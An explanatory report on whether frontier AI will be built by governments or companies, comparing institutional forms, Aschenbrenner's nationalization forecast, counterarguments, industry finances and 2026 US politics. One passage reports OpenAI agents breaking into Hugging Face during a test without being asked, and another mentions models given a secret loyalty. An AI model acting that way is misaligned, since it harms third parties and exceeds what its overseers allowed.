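# Whether frontier AI will be built by governments or by companies, and what that means for safety policy

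## What government-led and private development mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write software, analyze documents and work through long tasks on a computer. Private companies build them. Most of the leading companies are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI), and several are Chinese. Several of these companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Armies and intelligence services have an interest in AGI, and analysts disagree about whether governments will leave its development to companies, and whether they should.

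The disagreement is about institutional form, meaning who owns, funds, directs and oversees a frontier AI project, and how many such projects there are. People usually discuss it as a choice between government-led and private development, which is too coarse a distinction to be much use.

### What a frontier project consists of

A project needs computing power, money and people, and what comes out at the end is a very large file of numbers.

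Frontier AI requires a great deal of computing power ("compute"). To train a model, developers run many thousands of specialized chips for months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier AI as the models that have used the most training compute so far and may also threaten national security. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, in a data center that would draw five gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

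Most frontier AI developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate of who holds the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google and Meta both own chips and develop AI. But a government that seized a company such as Anthropic, and left its suppliers alone, would mostly get contracts for chips rather than the chips themselves.

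The money comes from private investors, customers and, increasingly, suppliers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by mid-2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Some of its backers have power over it that ordinary shareholders lack. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Broadcom, a chip company, finances Anthropic's chip rent with notes at 9% interest.

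The company decides what its staff work on. When Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model in November 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But no owner fully controls a project's staff, because researchers can quit. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* counts this among the reasons Beijing steers its AI companies without taking them over, since a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

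A model's weights are the file of numbers that holds everything it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it to drop its safeguards. Some companies publish their weights. Those that keep them secret have to defend them against theft, and RAND, an American research institute, grades such defenses on a five-level scale. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the third level about a year away with private investment and the fourth two to three years away. The fifth, which should hold against the best-funded hostile states, would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies. So even a wholly private project may need the government's help to protect its weights.

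### Five questions in place of one

The question of whether AI development is government-led or private combines five questions: who owns the project, who pays for it, who decides what it builds and releases, who oversees it, and how many such projects there are.

Even within one private company, ownership and control can be in different hands. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers do not run it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and that a separate trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

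The number of projects is also a separate matter. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a shareholder-owned "AGI Corp" that buys its competitors while the US government waives antitrust enforcement. That would be centralization (the reduction of several frontier projects to one) without nationalization.

Six arrangements cover most of what people propose or expect.

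| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides what it builds and releases | Who oversees it | How many projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly regulated company | Founders and investors | Investors, customers, suppliers | The company | Its own board; the state through general law and voluntary testing | Several |
| Licensed company | Founders and investors | Investors, customers, suppliers | The company, subject to a regulator's veto | A regulator and outside auditors | Several, probably few |
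| Defense contractor | Private shareholders | The state, as main customer | Largely the state, through its orders | State officials on site; security clearances; export rules | Several |
| Public–private partnership | Companies, sometimes with a state share | Companies and the state | Both, as their contract provides | Both, often through a joint board | One or several |
| Single national project | The state, or companies under its orders | Taxpayers | The state | The executive, and the legislature so far as it knows | One in the country |
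| Multinational project | Member states, sometimes with private investors | Members, in proportion to their shares | Member states, by weighted vote | A board of member governments | One among the members |

The idea of a licensed company is based on Belfield's proposals. Regulators already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments in advance. Belfield suggests that they might eventually do the same for frontier training runs, then decide after testing whether the developer may release the model. A company that refused to comply would lose access to advanced chips.

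"Public–private partnership" has the loosest meaning of these terms. In *AI Security Priorities*, it can mean little more than companies and agencies investing together in protecting AI systems. Belfield uses it for a much larger project in which the United States, its allies and the companies carry out frontier training runs together at heavily guarded sites. This project starts with a pilot, later brings in the remaining projects, and only then moves on to agreements with adversaries. By that stage, it is hard to distinguish from a multinational project.

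People usually compare a single national project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) studies a modern version, in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives a detailed blueprint for the multinational project. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI, so the engineers might be the same people as today. The Oxford Martin AI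 Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers" that would train frontier models to protect its members' sovereignty.

As of mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no publicly disclosed frontier AI project under a national government or an international body. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) documents governments' work on their own cloud computing, datasets and models, but none of this work shows a state running a frontier project.

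Defense contractors are the clearest example of companies that a state directs without owning. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman belong to private shareholders, and the US government typically holds no stake in them. Bostrom points out that the government nevertheless controls them more closely than it does almost any other private business. It is their main buyer, and it decides who gets a security clearance and what the companies may tell foreigners. It also places its own employees in their plants to monitor production, and under the Defense Production Act it can put its orders ahead of everyone else's.

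A government can also own part of a company without directing it. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. A 5% stake in Anthropic would not let the government direct the company, because the founders have a majority of the votes.

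The column on decisions matters most for safety policy. A project is government-led if the state decides what it builds and when, regardless of who owns the assets. This can happen through total nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of companies or their assets, or through soft nationalization, in which state control over companies grows step by step while they stay private.

### Why the form matters for safety

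Someone has to be able to stop work on a new model if the developer's tests turn up something alarming. At present that is normally the company. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in a November 2026 essay that the company's next big training run would wait at least six weeks, but this decision bound no other developer. In the same essay, UA.News reports, Amodei asked for a federal law under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Forethought's international project would go further and give the leaders of every founding member a switch that shuts down its data centers.

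The US government has already intervened once without a clear rule, directing a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after officials came to believe users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that the authority to delay or restrict a release remains unsettled, and that companies, cloud providers and agencies improvised.

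Whether a government or a company leads development also determines who sees the test results. Under the American executive order of June 2026, developers can choose whether to give the federal government access to a model for 30 days before release. The benchmarking is classified, so outsiders learn little either way. Access is also less useful to an agency that cannot interpret what it sees. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly argues that the ability of American public bodies to judge an AI service, or stop using it, depends on the expertise they have kept and the contracts they have signed. Many of these bodies use AI tools from the same few large firms.

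Government-led and private development also differ in accountability. A company's managers answer to a board, shareholders and the courts, while the head of a national project answers to a president and perhaps a legislature. Secrecy can weaken oversight of a national project, since the legislature may not know about it. Bostrom recalls that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died.

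Two wider dangers also depend on whether development is government-led or private. One is racing, which means moving faster, or with less care, because a rival may get there first. A developer that spends three months on extra safety tests gives its competitors three months to catch up. If they are close behind, it may lose its lead to a less careful developer, in which case the delay makes nobody safer. Bostrom worries about this most when a front-runner ought to pause so that its safety team can build and test further safeguards. A front-runner with a larger lead can pause for longer without being overtaken.

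Both companies and countries can race to build frontier AI. A single American project would have no American competitors, but China might respond by speeding up, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the net effect on the race between the two countries unclear. Competition also has benefits, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

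Power concentration means a few people or groups gaining decisive economic, military or political power by controlling advanced AI. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, all of which now require many people's cooperation. Forethought lists several reasons to expect more concentration if there is a single AGI project. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuses, such as giving a model a secret loyalty to one person. The project would face less pressure to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also probably grow close to the government, merging two centers of power.

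Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme scenario in which AI progress is so rapid that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. That project would share its power only if it chose to. A company could be the first to build AGI, so the danger does not require a state.

Merging AI projects reduces racing between them but concentrates power. Much of the disagreement over institutional form is about which of these two dangers to fear more.

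### Likely, desirable, and what to do meanwhile

Writers on this subject often fail to separate three questions: whether government-led or private development is likely, which is desirable, and what to do while the answer is unknown. The first requires a forecast about law, money and politics, and the second a judgment about risks and values. The third can have a good answer even if the other two do not.

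Even if the state will take over frontier AI development anyway, it doesn't follow that we should help it do so. People often draw this conclusion without asking whether a takeover would be good, or whether their help would make it more likely. Forethought's 2024 note addresses the forecast, its desirability and the response separately. It disputes in an appendix that centralization is inevitable, argues in the main text, with very low confidence, that it would probably be bad on balance, and recommends work that helps whether there is one project or several.

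People can also oppose the kind of development they expect. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last, because they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. Yet they consider a national project unacceptably dangerous, with a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. They want governments to build the means for an international halt.

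These questions affect one another. Bostrom compares his favored model only with alternatives that could realistically happen, because an option that nobody can bring about is a poor standard of comparison. Discussing how likely an outcome is can also change its likelihood. The Cairo Review argues that company leaders who liken AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for state control of their companies.

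Some preparation makes sense before anyone has settled the first two questions. Forethought makes this argument for its draft treaty for an international project. The author only tentatively thinks such a project is desirable, but a sudden change in political sentiment could lead governments to set one up quickly, and a design worked out beforehand would then be useful.

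## The case that the state will take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects this to happen whether or not people want it, though he also thinks the alternatives are worse.

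### Aschenbrenner's argument

He starts from the claim that AGI is near. He expected AI to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. AI systems would then take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He expects this to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce, by 2030, superintelligence, which is AI much smarter than humans.

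Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would determine military power. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He worries about superhuman hackers, and about swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent in a first strike. So he puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons rather than the internet.

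Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably couldn't protect superintelligence from foreign spies without the intelligence agencies. Anyone who copies the weights has the superintelligence. If China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority, a developer would need extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside secure government rooms and physical protection for its data centers. He thinks security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary.

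Aschenbrenner adds two arguments. The first is that democratic governments control armies, so they should also control superintelligence, the most powerful weapon, especially since a chief executive with sole command of it might be able to overthrow the government. The second is that companies racing each other will find it hard to slow down together when their safety tests look bad. Regulation might deal with this if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week and someone has to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China catches up.

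He concludes that the national security state will step in late and suddenly. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. For AI, the shock might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027.

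He suggests a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, which would look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than a seizure. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

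The comparison with contractors understates how much would change. Boeing and Lockheed Martin still compete with each other, whereas the laboratories in Aschenbrenner's scenario would become one project under state direction. Their shareholders might keep their shares, but that would make no difference to safety.

### What the Commission asked Congress to do

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) brought the idea to Congress, which had created the commission in 2000 to advise it on China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which the report defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

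Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defense orders.

The Commission did not specify a funding amount or a lead agency. It also did not say who would own the resulting system, whether the companies would merge, or who would decide what to release, and it attached no safety conditions. Reuters noted that the Commission stressed public–private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategy. The Commission held six public hearings that year, none specifically about AGI.

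If Congress did everything on this list, the government would become a very large customer with first claim on chips and equipment. That is compatible with Aschenbrenner's project, but also with the companies continuing to decide what they build. The two actions would give the state much less control than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests.

The proposal also conflicted with the politics of the time. Axios (2025) reported in February that both parties wanted to outcompete China, while the Trump administration and Congress planned a light-touch approach to the AI industry.

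### What Gladstone AI found at the laboratories

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a government-backed project would require. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI laboratories, special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data center builders and constitutional lawyers.

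In November 2024, a group that included former special forces operators toured an AI data center worth about $2 billion. One operator thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months.

The laboratories seemed no safer. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would let someone copy the company's most valuable model weights undetected. He said that managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months. Other researchers pointed out that spies might not need the weights, because some ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

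That conclusion is hard to check. Most of the sources are anonymous, many details are redacted, and the claim about penetration relies heavily on the judgment of former security officials, whose profession trains them to assume the worst. Several researchers also said that security had improved somewhat over the previous year. But one former OpenAI researcher gave a plausible reason for the weaknesses to persist. He guessed that company leaders expected a light punishment at most for bad security, whereas falling behind in the race would mean losing their chance at power and glory.

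Harris and Harris declined to debate whether the government should carry out a state project by nationalizing the laboratories, contracting with them or merely offering them incentives. They think the government will suddenly recognize the need for a project and then wish it had started the slow parts earlier.

Many of those slow parts would hinder a government project as much as a private one. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the chips that monitor servers, and the chips run even when the server is off. At one leading laboratory, well over half of the researchers were born abroad, according to a senior colleague, so the project would lose talent if it vetted strictly. The government's process for top secret clearances is too slow and misses publicly available information.

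The report therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that companies alone can't hold off a determined foreign state. It gives less support to the claim that the state must run the work. Some of its recommendations, such as regular briefings for laboratories on foreign threats, don't require a national project.

### Do states always take control of such technologies?

Another argument for a takeover relies on history rather than a forecast about superintelligence. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) claims that governments have taken authority over every technology that materially changes state power. He cites nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, some of which began in government programs and others in private companies.

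Grogan describes government authority only over national security uses of a technology, and he says explicitly that this does not mean ownership of the underlying science. The US government, for example, runs classified networks separate from the public internet, which companies built and run. An AI industry that followed this pattern would have a secret military branch and a private commercial one. Read this way, Grogan's rule is close to a truism, since governments nearly always control what their own armies do with a technology.

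Cryptography fits the pattern badly. The government classified it as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but the technology spread beyond government control. Grogan acknowledges that model weights are easy to copy too.

His main example from 2026 is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, but in February it instead told federal agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The state stopped being Anthropic's customer but did not take over the company.

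Grogan also thinks open-weight models let governments avoid such disputes, because nobody can withdraw a model once the government has its own copy. If those models were as good as the best private ones, the state would have little reason to run a frontier laboratory. But the leading companies have not lost their advantage the way he described. In September 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

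### Warnings and taunts from the industry

The Anthropic dispute led technology executives to talk openly about nationalization. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told an investors' summit that an industry would bring nationalization on itself if it took away everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the armed forces. Futurism reports that Elon Musk called this a good point.

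In Karp's account, a political backlash leads the state to take over, and this could happen well before superintelligence. An industry that angers both office workers and generals has few defenders. But his warning also serves Palantir's interests, because it pressures AI companies to work with the military on terms that suit Palantir's customers.

At about the same time, Sam Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He was talking about what might be desirable, though Futurism takes this to mean that he expected nationalization in the long run. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, when he speculated about the government nationalizing AI companies, he said that he didn't know what would happen, but that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

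In September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman agreed. Sacks replied that they were the frontier, so they should "go ahead" and slow down, and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* (2026) reports that he told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead the company. Trump also rejected calls for stronger guardrails.

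This fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's forecast. The heads of two leading laboratories were saying publicly that the technology was moving too fast for safety, and he had expected roughly that consensus to bring the government in. Instead, the president and one of his best-known allies on AI told the laboratory heads to deal with the problem themselves.

### Expropriation in the name of democracy

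Some people on the American left want the state to take over the AI companies for reasons that have little to do with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (late October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to a handful of very rich men controlling a technology that he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. He also expects it to wipe out white-collar jobs. To show how much these men decide for everyone else, he cites a bill that Anthropic is promoting. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

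*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) explained that the owners should get nothing, after some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He calls the takeover a "sovereignty question" about whether the people or the owners rule, and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

This case doesn't depend on AGI being near. Ackerman isn't sure whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and thinks the public should take them over either way. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They want the government to take over the two companies if investors abandon them, so that their models serve democratic values rather than profits. A financial crash would weaken Aschenbrenner's case, since it would suggest that AI had disappointed, but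 it is the condition for the takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose.

The left-wing case is much weaker as a forecast than as an argument. Ackerman admits that none of the books that inspired him proposed nationalization, and says he wants the left to get comfortable with the idea.

Senator Bernie Sanders has the most concrete plan. In June 2026 he announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund, according to *Fortune* (2026). The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account. Sanders argues that the public should own a share of AI because it was "built on our collective intelligence". Ilya Somin, a law professor, objects in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate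 AI Firms* (2026) that the plan would violate the Constitution's Takings Clause.

Trump has shown interest in public stakes too. That same week he said that a government share in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as quoted by Gizmodo. His administration had already converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in Intel. Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, disagreed with the idea and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

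Some people on both the left and the right support state ownership of part of these companies. Sanders's bill would come closest to a takeover because it would give the government half the shares and a veto. The veto would let the government stop a project, but it would not provide the staff or the authority to design another.

### From caring to running

Events in 2025 and 2026 have strengthened several of Aschenbrenner's premises. He expected the US government to be frightened when an AI system hacked on its own. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking abilities. The attack also makes it more plausible that AGI is near, since many agents worked together to carry it out and nobody had asked them to.

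The military premise has gained less support. Grogan cites reports that American forces used Claude during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026, and the Pentagon's fight over Claude's terms of use suggests that it values the model highly. But a model can be valuable without deciding wars, and nothing so far has tested the claim that a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive.

The government now cares about frontier AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order restricting two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that applied only to foreign nationals. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship, after what the company says was about 90 minutes' warning.

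Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from the state caring about AI to the state running the project. Each of his premises gives the government a reason to do something, but usually something short of that. If spies are the problem, the government can require better security and help to provide it. If the military needs AI, it can buy AI. If a chief executive might misuse a powerful model, Congress can restrict how companies use it. Even during Covid, when the US government spent trillions of dollars on its response, it bought its vaccines from private companies.

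The proposals before American politicians in late 2026 were also smaller. Freedom Bunker describes Senate negotiations over a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in court, and a House bill that would let the homeland security secretary order AI products to shut down. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an agency that can inspect laboratories and order a pause. None of these measures would have officials build a model themselves. Sacks, who dreads such rules, was asked in November about a future in which only the government could use the tools. He didn't think it would go that far, and predicted a federal department that would approve frontier models before release.

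Aschenbrenner makes the good counterpoint that all of this takes too long. If AI systems automate AI research and make years of progress in months, a court case over a blocked release could outlast the intelligence explosion. Someone would have to decide within days whether to slow down, and separate companies couldn't easily pool their chips or agree on a pause. Under those conditions, even officials who dislike direct state command would start to see it as necessary.

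The takeover forecast holds only if AGI is near, progress is too rapid for ordinary law and contracts to keep up, and officials notice in time. If AI improves quickly but over several years, the government can tighten its rules as it goes and may never need to run a laboratory. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, questions whether Aschenbrenner's scenario is very likely even if the technology arrives as he expects.

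Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028. In November 2026 the laboratories had not merged, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. He treats the takeover as inevitable and says that only its timing is open. This makes his general claim very hard to refute, so it is more useful to track whether his dates hold.

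## The case that development will stay private

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, answered Aschenbrenner a month after *Situational Awareness* came out. His essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024) accepts that AI investment will grow enormously and be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he denies that a government takeover follows.

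### Electricity or the bomb?

Tabarrok objects that the same premises would have predicted government takeovers that never happened. Electricity also spread quickly and became essential to war, since every tank, every missile and the factories that make them depend on it. Yet there was no Manhattan Project for electricity. He thinks the same is true of explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Armies need all of these, but governments mostly buy them like other customers, and often aren't the largest customer.

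His explanation is that a government only needs to guard the last few steps of production. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a country that has both still can't build one without the right engineers and blueprints. So guarding only the last steps costs far less than nationalizing an industry and protects the secrets just as well. Tabarrok regards nuclear weapons as an outlier, because governments directly oversee so much of their supply chain.

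Whether AGI is more like electricity or the bomb then depends on how much an army has to add to a model before it has a weapon. Tabarrok thinks it has to add a lot. He takes his evidence from Aschenbrenner, who called the models of 2024 "hobbled" without tools and background information. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% on its own and 14% to 23% inside Devin, a product whose makers had built their own software around the model. An army could likewise take a commercial model and add its own plans and intelligence, which it already knows how to keep secret.

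His main concession is that governments will fight hard to keep AGI from everyone else if it is a single system that can complete any task on command. Developers often describe something close to this when they call their technology decisive, but they are describing systems they hope to build, and they have an incentive to impress investors.

The historical examples apply only partly, because a spy could steal a model by copying a file, which is impossible with a steel industry. One reader of the essay pointed out that a few engineers can write the software around a model in a few months, so keeping that software secret would give little protection. The hard step for a rival is training the model, so a government would want to guard that step. This is a good objection, but a government can guard training without directing the work.

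The evidence about hobbled models is also out of date. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any secret military technology. The Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models suggests that officials already considered them dangerous. But the order left Anthropic in private hands, which fits Tabarrok's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's.

Electricity is also an awkward example because Britain and France both nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Tabarrok gives good reasons to think that military value alone doesn't lead to state ownership. But he doesn't address the reasons Ackerman and Sanders give for a takeover, which are about jobs, wealth and who should rule.

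### The money a state would have to replace

Private AI development has also grown very large since Tabarrok wrote. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. The largest technology companies spend even more on data centers and other long-lived assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up these companies' own forecasts for 2026.

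| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But the total is about 80 times the $8.9 billion that the US government put into Intel, and in the third quarter the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

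A government that wanted to fund frontier AI itself would have to find sums on this scale every year, on top of the cost of buying the companies. It would also have to decide what to do about their customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If a national project took over its chips and best researchers for secret work, businesses that use Claude would get worse service or none, and Anthropic would lose revenue it needs to meet those commitments.

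This is a strong argument against total nationalization but a weaker one against government-led development in general, because a state can tell a company what to build while investors keep funding it.

Private money might also run short. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four big spenders lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow.

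The companies have borrowed and can keep borrowing for a while. But if lenders lose patience before AI pays for itself, the government is the obvious place to go for help, and it could attach conditions. The size of the private effort therefore makes a government takeover expensive during the boom but may make one more likely if the boom ends.

### A White House that dislikes rules but likes shares

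The Trump administration seems unlikely to take over AI companies, since it won't even make them follow safety rules. In September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the safety accord he signed with technology executives that month is voluntary.

The industry also has plenty of money to defend itself with. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns.

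A president who seized Anthropic on bad terms would also anger its shareholders, who include two of the country's largest companies and many small savers. AI companies began selling shares to the public in 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, passing the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion.

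But Trump's dislike of regulation doesn't extend to state ownership. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that his administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026. It also reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders, told him that a 50% public stake was too much, and offered to work with him on the general idea. So at least one of the companies that would supposedly resist state ownership was willing to negotiate the size of the public stake.

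Trump has since considered a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He said it was "probably not too late", and White House officials told reporters to take the idea seriously, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia doesn't need the government's help. As of December 1, Trump hadn't raised the idea with the company.

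Trump had already intervened in Nvidia's management. In November its board removed the chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal scandal, then reinstated him under pressure from Trump. *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), from the progressive site Common Dreams, quotes the former labor secretary Robert Reich, who thinks the government now treats Nvidia as too important to fail. Nvidia had made up 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The government influenced who ran Nvidia without owning any of it. That falls far short of directing its research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that this White House leaves AI companies alone.

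### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans (Franzen 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry*).

The midterm results were mixed, but they weakened the argument from lobbying power. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. It also spent more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First, a rival network that Amodei helps to fund, spent more than $63 million on 17 candidates who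 favor stricter rules, 10 of whom won. AI companies' money was therefore on both sides of the argument over regulation, but neither network was campaigning for a state takeover.

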